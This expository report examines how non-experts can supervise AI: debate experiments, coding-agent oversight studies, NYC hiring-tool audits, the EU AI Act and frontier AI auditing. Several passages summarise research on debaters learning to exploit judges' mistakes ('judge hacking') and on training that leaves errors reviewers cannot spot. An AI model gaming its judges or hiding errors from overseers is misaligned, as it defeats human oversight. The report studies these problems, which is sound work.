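In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The method depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave judges pairs of statements like these, about American policy in the 1970s:

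- The United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market.
- The United States paid for exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight, then changed its priorities after concluding that it was not viable.

The researchers counted the first statement as true. A debate went like this:

1. The judge chose a statement and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
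2. Two copies of the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote up to 100 words in defence of one statement, without seeing what the other was writing.
3. Each copy read the other's argument and wrote again. They did this twice, making three rounds in all.
4. The judge read the whole exchange, chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

One debater cited Concorde, the British-French airliner, and a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States. The other wrote that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can dismiss the second debater's claim at once, but one who has never heard of it must decide which debater is making things up.

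In consultancy, the comparison procedure, a single AI adviser argues for one of the two statements, and the judge can question it between rounds. The adviser defends the wrong statement half the time. If it argued that supersonic airliners had never worked, Concorde would come up only if the judge thought to ask about it.

The answer to this question is less clear-cut than its scoring suggests. Congress paid for work on a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, and cut off the money in 1971, so there is a good deal of truth in the "false" statement. The debater on the "true" side claimed that the 1973 ban restricted a functioning market, but said in the same speech that Concorde's commercial service did not begin until 1976. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be due to flaws in the questions.

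### Early experiments with hidden stories

The early experiments turned people into non-experts by hiding a text from them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) asked judges difficult questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The human debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference between the two procedures disappeared.

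A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, the researchers also made the debaters and advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince the judge. Judges then reached the right answer more often with debate and less often with a single adviser. Levy expected skilled debaters to look better than real experts, but in these experiments skill helped the correct side more, at least when both sides were equally skilled.

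The mistakes that Michael and colleagues examined show how much a judge relies on a capable honest debater. In 46% of the wrong decisions after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the wrong decisions, judges ended the debate too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so neither debater could respond to their final reasoning.

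Both teams made the judge's job easier than it might be outside a laboratory, because a judge who could not read the story could still be sure that a quotation came from it. Khan and colleagues also trained and tested 30 recruits and kept only the best 21. Their 88% accuracy is therefore a good result for practised judges with some verified evidence, but probably too high an estimate for other judges.

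### Can debate correct people's mistaken beliefs?

The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment had neither advantage. They were volunteers from an online recruitment site, and the questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, quantum computers and manufactured organs. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so the judges could not check what they said. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general subject, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged this balance to see whether debate could change people's minds in the right direction.

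| What the judges did | Judges | Right at the start | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 57.1% |

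The paper gives a total of 507 judges, although these groups add up to 493. Of the five changes, only the improvement among the 92 people who simply read a debate was statistically significant. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. People who questioned a single adviser changed their minds more often, but 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

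After the debate, 39 of the 92 judges still chose the wrong statement. Someone who knew 15 answers out of 100 and guessed the rest would do about as well on average. The 95% confidence interval for the judges' 57.6% accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so they may have been no better than chance, even though they had clearly improved.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser is also uncertain. The debate group's final score was 9 percentage points higher, but the interval runs from about 6 points in favour of the adviser to 24 in favour of debate. The debate group had started 10 points lower, which gave it more room to improve.

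Prior knowledge still mattered after the debate. Scores rose from 62% to 70% among the 47 judges who started with a correct general belief, and from 20% to 44% among the 45 who started with a false one. Debate seems to have made up for some of what the second group didn't know, but they still scored below chance.

Combining independent judgments gave the best results. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. By simple majority, 43.1% of the groups were right before the debate and 62.5% after it. The researchers then weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so that one judge at 90 could outvote two at 40. With weighting, 45.8% of the groups were right before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest final score. But weighting added only two correct groups after the debate, for a total of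 47, and the other 25 were still wrong.

Discussion, by contrast, made people more confident without making them more accurate. The 127 judges who talked the debate over with others scored 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The single adviser raised confidence more, from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. Confidence was still somewhat related to accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or above were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

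### The danger of a single adviser

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* because many people have strong views about it, whereas few do about mirror life. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the mainstream science and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In both procedures, the judges could question the AI systems.

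Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. This ten-point difference in final accuracy is stronger evidence for debate than the nine-point difference in the later experiment because it is based on far more decisions, although each judge made several of them. Among the sceptical judges, however, debate's advantage was under five points and could have been due to chance.

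In consultancy, a single adviser strongly influenced judges, which the average doesn't show. In 83 sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, and judges ended with the right answer in 75% of them. When the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, which happened in another 140 sessions, judges ended with the right answer only 49% of the time. Good advice was more persuasive than bad advice, but both often changed judges' minds. A recruiter who hears only the vendor's explanation of a score is in much the same position as these judges.

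Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident in both procedures, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how confident someone is in an answer and whether it is right (1) or wrong (0). An answer given with 90% confidence contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they listened to a single adviser. If their ratings are treated as probabilities, judges in consultancies would have scored better by always saying 50%.

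### AI judges and debaters who exploit mistakes

A company that wants to check thousands of answers a day might replace the human judge with a cheaper AI model. When Carro and colleagues tried this, the results varied widely. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change was not quite statistically significant. Larger models could probably answer many of the questions correctly without the debate, so it could help them little and might mislead them. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, which reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

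Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. In one test by Carro and colleagues, three copies of the same model discussed each debate and had to agree on an answer, and their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In the versions without forced agreement, an outnumbered copy switched to the majority's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. This roughly fits Goldman's argument about independent experts, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But the researchers also gave the members of the mixed panels different personalities, so the variety of models may not fully explain the improvement.

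The same paper also reviews known weaknesses of debate. Ethan Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expert evidence has the same limit, and the judge may not know when it applies.

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues describe a more worrying weakness, which they call judge hacking. If judges tend to believe whichever side gives more dates and figures, training debaters to win will produce debaters that give plenty of dates and figures, whether or not they are accurate. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI model as judge, accuracy went up, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In a more encouraging experiment by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, training with debate led to less cheating than a standard method that relies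 on feedback from an AI model.

The debaters in the supersonic example were ordinary models following written instructions. They had not been trained to exploit human judges and had no information about what the judge believed. Results could be considerably worse with debaters trained against thousands of judges. Voudouris and colleagues suggest using a varied jury, since the same trick is less likely to work on everybody. The results from the 72 groups of three are some of the first evidence that combining human judges helps, but they do not show that it stops deliberate manipulation.

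### Checking an AI's work alone

Most people who supervise AI at work have no opposing side to listen to. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on request. All knew at least basic Python, a common programming language, so none was a complete layperson. Each had six short tasks, such as adding up members' bills or merging overlapping class times.

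The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In another two, its code failed the automatic checks, so the participant could see that something was wrong. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a defect. Participants resolved just 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Hidden defects resolved | Rate |
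|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 2 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 18 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 8 | 57.1% |

The trend makes sense, but the groups at either end are very small. If the beginners had resolved two more defects, their rate would have doubled to 33%. If each task is treated as a separate trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 48% for beginners and from 29% to 82% for advanced programmers. The study supports the general idea that programming skill helps, though the correlation is only just statistically significant. It doesn't show how much skill an overseer needs, and even the advanced programmers let six of their 14 hidden defects through.

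People who often handed long tasks to AI agents did not resolve detectably more defects than people who seldom did. A study of 36 people could miss a modest effect, but the result suggests that familiarity with AI tools is no substitute for knowledge of the subject. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns how to phrase a request and what the answers usually look like, but that doesn't tell them whether the code handles refunds correctly. Similarly, many of the federal judges in the Northwestern survey had used AI tools, which is little evidence of how well they could assess an expert's statistical model.

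Participants also usually didn't know when they had failed. They rated their confidence from one to five, and in 34 of the 43 failures with a rating (79%) they gave a four or a five. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they resolved the defect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and many learned that they had approved faulty code. They resolved more hidden defects in the second half (18 of 35) than in the first half (10 of 36), but their confidence hardly changed.

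The time people spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had resolved the hidden defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect, so a manager can't conclude that slower reviewers are more careful. But a reviewer who approves everything in seconds is unlikely to find many defects.

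### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, so laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. Often they ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. Only 35 cases involved a test or other evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those, participants had the evidence but misread it.

In the billing task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total, but the agent's code ignored them. A useful check was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect. Nine of the 12 people who had this defect resolved it.

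In another task, the program had to merge overlapping class times. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten o'clock and another starting at ten. Only one person in 12 resolved that defect. An office manager with no programming knowledge could understand the defect and test for it, but would have to think of testing the exact boundary. Experienced programmers learn to do this because so many errors occur there. A layperson who knew the gym's timetable well might think of it too.

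People also seemed to look harder after an obvious failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with such a failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, an overseer who sees mostly correct output will be least alert when a rare error arrives.

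### Planted errors in AI ratings

Programming is unusual because a test can show whether the code works, whereas many overseers have to check a judgment. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos from one to five on ten qualities, including accuracy, examples and pace. The raters then saw an AI system's scores and explanations for the same videos and said how far they agreed. The researchers had warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but had secretly replaced some of its scores with bad ones, each at least two points away from the original.

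The raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged fair to include, and with 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out, which on a five-point scale means swapping the best score for the worst.

Suppose 10 of every 100 AI ratings are badly wrong in ordinary use. At these rates, reviewers would flag about four of the bad ratings and nine of the 90 good ones. About two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms, and about six bad ratings would get through.

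Raters also did not always act on the errors they noticed. They could change their own scores after seeing the AI's, but did so in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a sound rating. This was partly good, because it meant a bad AI score seldom displaced the opinion a rater had already formed. The genuine AI feedback may even have helped. On unaltered items, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, although no comparison group rated the videos twice without AI feedback.

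In one video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI system noticed the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. The raters had teaching experience, but spotting this error required knowledge of biology. The astronomers who could not pass as gravitational-wave physicists had a similar problem. An organisation that describes its reviewers as "experts" should be able to say what they are experts in.

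### What can opposing arguments replace?

The success rates from the debates and the coding tasks aren't directly comparable, because a judge who guesses between two statements will be right half the time, while a participant is very unlikely to repair hidden code by guessing. Comparing what each task demands is more useful. To fix the refund defect, a participant had to suspect that refunds might be a problem, think of a test, understand the result and get the code corrected. An opponent in a debate could have done the first two steps by telling the participant to enter a £50 charge and a £50 refund, which anyone can see should total zero.

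So structured argument can replace some of the knowledge an overseer needs to find a problem, but it helps less when the overseer can't check what the two sides claim. Judges did well when they could rely on genuine quotations from the hidden story, and much less well when one debater said that supersonic airliners existed and the other said they didn't. The experiments differed in too many other ways to prove that verified evidence was the reason, but the court cases fit the same pattern. Seema Misra's expert could only suggest what might have gone wrong with Horizon, while the later claimants' expert could point to the error log.

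None of these experiments both had a second specialist look for faults in an AI agent's work and required that specialist to give the overseer a test demonstrating each fault. This combination would probably help with programs, where the test gives a clear result. It would help less with the teaching videos, because two competent people could watch the same minute and disagree about its pace.

### How far do the results carry over?

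The 57.6% result is probably a poor estimate of how well a judge would do in a real court. A trial lasts far longer than three rounds of 100 words. Unlike in the experiments, lawyers can cross-examine the experts, and the judge can demand documents or order a test, as one did before letting a school open near a suspected earthquake fault. Judges also weigh arguments for a living, unlike most volunteers on a recruitment site.

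In other ways the experiments were easier than a lawsuit. Both debaters were copies of the same model, so neither side had a better advocate, more money or exclusive access to the evidence. Many judges who appointed neutral experts did so because one party had no expert, which makes the lawsuit closer to consultancy than to debate. The experimenters also guaranteed that one of the two statements was right. In the hiring case, both statisticians are right about the numbers but disagree about what the tool should count.

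Some people who work on debate are cautious about this kind of question. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute co-written by Irving, considers how people could check safety research done by AI systems. It calls a task "fuzzy" when the task has no clear criteria for success. Debate is supposed to break a hard question into parts that a person can judge easily, but the paper points out that some of those parts may be fuzzy too. For example, someone must still decide how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour elsewhere. The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, but it describes a regulator's position well.

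Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to become harder for people to spot. Training a system on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. Dissanayake's team and Dong's team inserted errors by hand, without selecting them for their ability to get past reviewers, so people might miss more of the errors that remain in a heavily trained system.

For regulators, the coding study is probably the closer comparison, but each of its programs was a single function, and most people finished in about ten minutes or less. Toyota's throttle software ran to more than 280,000 lines. A regulator can assign a team for months and use programs that search for common faults, so it should do much better than one person with a laptop. It can still miss things, as two software firms did when they reviewed the breath-test code and overlooked an adjustment. The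 study's participants also knew that nothing serious depended on their work, and at least one admitted to checking less for that reason. An official deciding whether to approve a dangerous model would presumably try harder, but 79% of the rated failures came from people who already felt sure they had done enough.

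## What must AI auditors and the people who rely on them know?

Someone who can't check an AI system well, like many of the people in the coding study, may do better to rely on an auditor. The auditor tests the system and writes a report. An official makes sure that companies get the audits the law requires and that the audits follow the rules. A reader, such as an employer choosing a hiring tool, a company director or a judge, then acts on the report without repeating the tests.

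New York City has tried this with hiring tools since July 2023. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must get a bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity but need not cover age, so even a flawless one might not show the applicants in the hiring case, who are all over forty, how the tool treats people their age.

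### Calculating the impact ratio

The formulas come from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a tool puts a group at a disadvantage. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

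The same formulas work for age. In the hiring case, they give these results:

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants | Impact ratio for older applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-floor jobs | 360 ÷ 800 = 45% | 260 ÷ 400 = 65% | 0.45 ÷ 0.65 = 0.69 |
| Head-office jobs | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | 120 ÷ 600 = 20% | 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50 |
| All jobs | 380 ÷ 1,000 = 38% | 380 ÷ 1,000 = 38% | 0.38 ÷ 0.38 = 1.00 |

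An auditor who reported only the bottom row would report a perfect ratio for a tool whose ratio is below four-fifths in both kinds of job. New York's rules permit this. They also let an auditor combine data from several employers. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers from the department, confirms that those employers need not have used the tool for the same type of job.

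Audits of tools that give scores can also miss differences in who gets an interview. The auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median, the middle score of all the applicants. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if recruiters interview only the 100 highest scorers, and 20 of those are older, then 2% of older applicants and 8% of younger ones get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

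A reader can do all of this arithmetic. An auditor needs a practitioner's knowledge of statistics, and must also find out how recruiters use the scores, which can't be learned from the scores alone. Yet the city has no list of approved auditors and doesn't require any qualification. Its rules on who can be an auditor deal almost entirely with independence, excluding people who helped to make or distribute the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

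### What New York's audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that companies had published under the law by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team released its data and code so that others could check the results.

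In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The department's own example shows how much this can matter. The tool in the example selected 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown, and the calculation ignores them. Gerchick and colleagues suggest working out the extremes:

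- If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.51.
- If all 250 were Black and the tool selected every one, the rate would be 420 ÷ 640, or 66%, and the ratio to the white rate would be 1.27.

Neither extreme is likely. If the 250 had the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.94, assuming the white rate stayed the same. That range still spans the four-fifths line. In the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one.

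Small groups are a problem even when no data are missing. In the same example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group this small, but then the audit's readers don't learn how the tool treats that group.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had supplied the applicants' scores, so the results showed nothing about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real results, and the department set no requirements for how to produce that data. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with enough applicants the ratios will come out close to 1, however biased the real tool is. A reader needs no advanced statistics to understand this, but would have to read the description of the data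 as well as the ratios to notice it.

In other cases, the data were real but may have come mostly from other employers. Audits published by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of tools made by HireVue, seemed to share some underlying results. This may be legal, since employers can pool their data. But an applicant to JetBlue who reads its audit can't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

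Many employers may have published no audits. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although nearly all of these companies use software to manage applications. Lucas Wright and colleagues, who found 13 audit reports in an earlier search, called this "null compliance". The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters do none of these things and skip the audit, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. To check, an official would have to ask recruiters how they use the scores or watch them work.

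### Why did the city find so little?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

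The department hasn't confirmed the 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted what they should. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so even a perfect review could not have found an employer that had ignored the law.

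The department acknowledged that it lacked technical skill. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department had an arrangement to get help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation but seldom used it, even to decide whether a tool fell under the law. Its staff also didn't use the formal "Enforcement Workbook" they had for these reviews. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller blamed the poor reviews on this failure to follow procedure.

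The faults that Gerchick and colleagues found in published audits support this explanation, because an official could notice many of them without being a statistician:

| Fault | How common | What an official needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| No date for when the employer began using the tool | 86% of audits | A list of what the law requires |
| An impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits | The definition of the ratio |
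| A selection rate that doesn't match the numbers beside it | Not counted | A calculator |
| Random numbers in place of real scores | Not counted | Working knowledge of how to test a tool |
| Pooled data that hide a gap | Impossible to tell from the reports | The underlying data and a statistician |

A ratio above 1 is a reason to ask questions, and an official with a checklist would at least have asked them. But it doesn't prove a violation. Such ratios generally appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

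Skill and procedure aren't completely separate, because someone who doesn't understand how a hiring tool works may not realise that a case needs a specialist. A procedure can deal with this by automatically sending certain cases to a specialist, such as every audit that uses test data. The Comptroller's review can't show how many of the 17 problems the workbook alone would have caught, because nobody repeated the department's review using the workbook.

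Complaints were an unreliable way to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had received very few complaints and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but the low number of complaints was poor evidence that violations were rare.

The department also blamed a shortage of resources, which is a reasonable excuse for not searching for more violators but a weaker one for finding so little in the 32 audits it had already chosen to read. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to investigate all 17 possible violations or to study why so few people complained.

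Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division since Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale defends companies in such investigations, so it has some reason to stress the danger. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. But no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public so far. Even under strict enforcement, employers could keep using a tool with a terrible impact ratio, because the law requires them to publish the result but doesn't require them to act on it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

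### What European law expects of overseers

Unlike New York's law, which regulates the audit, the EU's AI Act also regulates the people who use the tool. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the overseer can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, resist trusting it automatically, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires employers to choose competent overseers, but neither article sets an exam or names a qualification.

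Article 4 concerns staff more broadly. As adopted in 2024, it required organisations that make or use AI to take steps to give their staff enough "AI literacy" for their work. The 2026 amendments came from a proposal to replace this requirement with a duty on governments and the European Commission to encourage literacy, so employers should check their current duty in the amended Act.

A recruiter could satisfy a loose reading of these rules by taking a one-hour course on how AI works. The recruiter would benefit more from knowing that this tool rewards recent experience and which groups tend to have less of it, and from knowing how to send an odd score back for review. The coding study suggested that regular use of AI doesn't teach people to find its mistakes, and a general course may not either.

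### Auditing the most advanced developers

A hiring audit can rely on a few counts of applicants, but an audit of a company that builds the most advanced, or frontier, models must cover much more, including whether someone could steal a model or use it for cyberattacks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of private auditors who would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. Some of these researchers work for organisations that already test AI models and might get more work under the proposal.

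They want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Hardly anyone has all four, so they suggest that auditing firms form teams or hire subcontractors. The auditors, rather than the company, should be able to choose what to measure. On independence, the proposal goes much further than New York's rules:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties.
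- Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People would have to wait before moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction.
- A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

The company being audited would probably still pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits, because an auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient.

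They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at the whole company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

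The levels would help a non-expert separate what the auditor concluded from how much of that conclusion depends on the company's word, a distinction that a confidently written report can blur. If NASA's report had carried a label showing how much its engineers had taken on trust from Toyota, the transport secretary might have been more careful, though he ignored a plain warning in the report itself.

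An audit also goes out of date. New York lets an employer rely on the same audit for a year, and many published audits gave no version number, so a reader couldn't tell whether the tool had changed. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Automated monitoring could catch some changes between full audits.

Outsiders might see only a summary, with the full report going to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. This protects trade secrets and security, but directors would often be the only people outside management to see the details. A board that knows little about AI should have someone with a practitioner's knowledge read the full report before it votes.

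### What can an auditor learn from outputs alone?

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of access. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define them as follows:

- *Black-box access*: the auditor can give the system inputs and see its outputs.
- *White-box access*: the auditor can also inspect the inside of the model, such as the numbers set in training.
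- *Outside-the-box access*: the auditor can see how the company built and uses the system, including its code, documents, data and internal test results.

Auditors can establish a good deal from outputs alone. In the hiring case, an auditor with only black-box access could submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year. If the one with the earlier year consistently scores lower, the tool is responding to the year, whatever the vendor says about its design.

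Showing that something doesn't happen is much harder. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions, and it refuses them all. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is then about 0.3%, so a million similar requests could still produce up to 3,000 dangerous answers. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test. As Owotogbe and colleagues point out, evidence about one kind of change doesn't carry over to every other kind. For example, an image classifier that works on grainy pictures may still fail on pictures taken in fog.

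The outputs also can't show whether the vendor tested five versions and submitted the best one, or whether customers use the version that the auditor saw. To find out, the auditor needs company records and interviews with staff. Black-box tests of a frontier developer's public product reveal nothing about a more powerful model that the company uses only internally.

The risk may also lie outside the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares AI audits with those in aviation, where auditors test how the parts of an aircraft work together as well as each part separately. An auditor who looks only at a hiring tool could find its scores fair but miss unfair interviews caused by recruiters who use a high cut-off or trust the scores only when they confirm a hunch.

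Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about AI audits that look at how a system's parts, users and surroundings interact. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed or described an audit method rather than applying an existing one, and the proposals included more than 28 approaches. The database search ended in November 2024, so the review misses two years of fast growth. Owotogbe's team has since asked 128 practitioners about 43 requirements for audits of how reliably AI works as conditions change, and found strong support for 41 of them. But nobody has yet tested whether following the requirements improves real audits. So when a company says that its AI has passed an audit, a reader can't assume that the auditor followed an established method.

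### Questions for any audit

A reader without technical training can still ask most of the questions that would have exposed the problems in New York. Some of the answers will need another specialist to judge them:

| Subject | What any reader can ask | What another specialist may have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which version, which uses and which groups of people did the auditor examine? | Do the results carry over to the version in use now? |
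| Access | Did the auditor only run the system, or also see data, records and staff? | Was that enough to support the conclusion? |
| Independence | Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could change or withhold the report? | Did the choice of method favour the client? |
| Criteria | What result would have counted as a failure, and who decided that beforehand? | Does the measurement capture the harm that matters? |
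| Untested cases | Which people, uses or conditions did the results leave out? | Could any of them change the conclusion? |
| Disagreement | Did the company or another expert dispute anything, and where is the objection? | Who is right about the method? |

In the hiring case, an employer who asked about scope would then ask for the results for each job and see the gap. An employer who asked about criteria would learn that a Local Law 144 audit has no failing result. Neither question requires knowledge of statistics. But if the vendor answered with a complicated statistical adjustment, the employer would need a second statistician, with access to the data, to check it.

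Specialist time is expensive, so the audit's reader should first narrow the question. A specialist could take weeks to answer "Is this a good audit?" but might need only an afternoon to answer "Would the result change if you left out recent experience?", provided the vendor hands over the data.

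## How can courts decide disputes about AI?

A judge can ask an auditor any question an employer can, and can also order the vendor to hand over missing information. But the judge must then decide the case, even if nobody can fully explain what the AI system did.

### What is different about a trained model?

Trained models are harder to examine than ordinary software in four ways, although courts have met a version of each problem before:

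| Problem | Earlier example | What a trained model adds |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is hard to find | Two firms read the Alcotest's code and missed an adjustment | There may be no readable rule to find |
| The fault doesn't always appear | Horizon's bugs affected some branches and not others | The same input can give different outputs when nothing is broken |
| The maker can't explain the result | Toyota's suspected memory fault would have left no trace | The maker may have a complete record and still not know the reason |
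| The system has changed since | Mr Justice Fraser judged three versions of Horizon separately | A developer may replace a model several times before trial |

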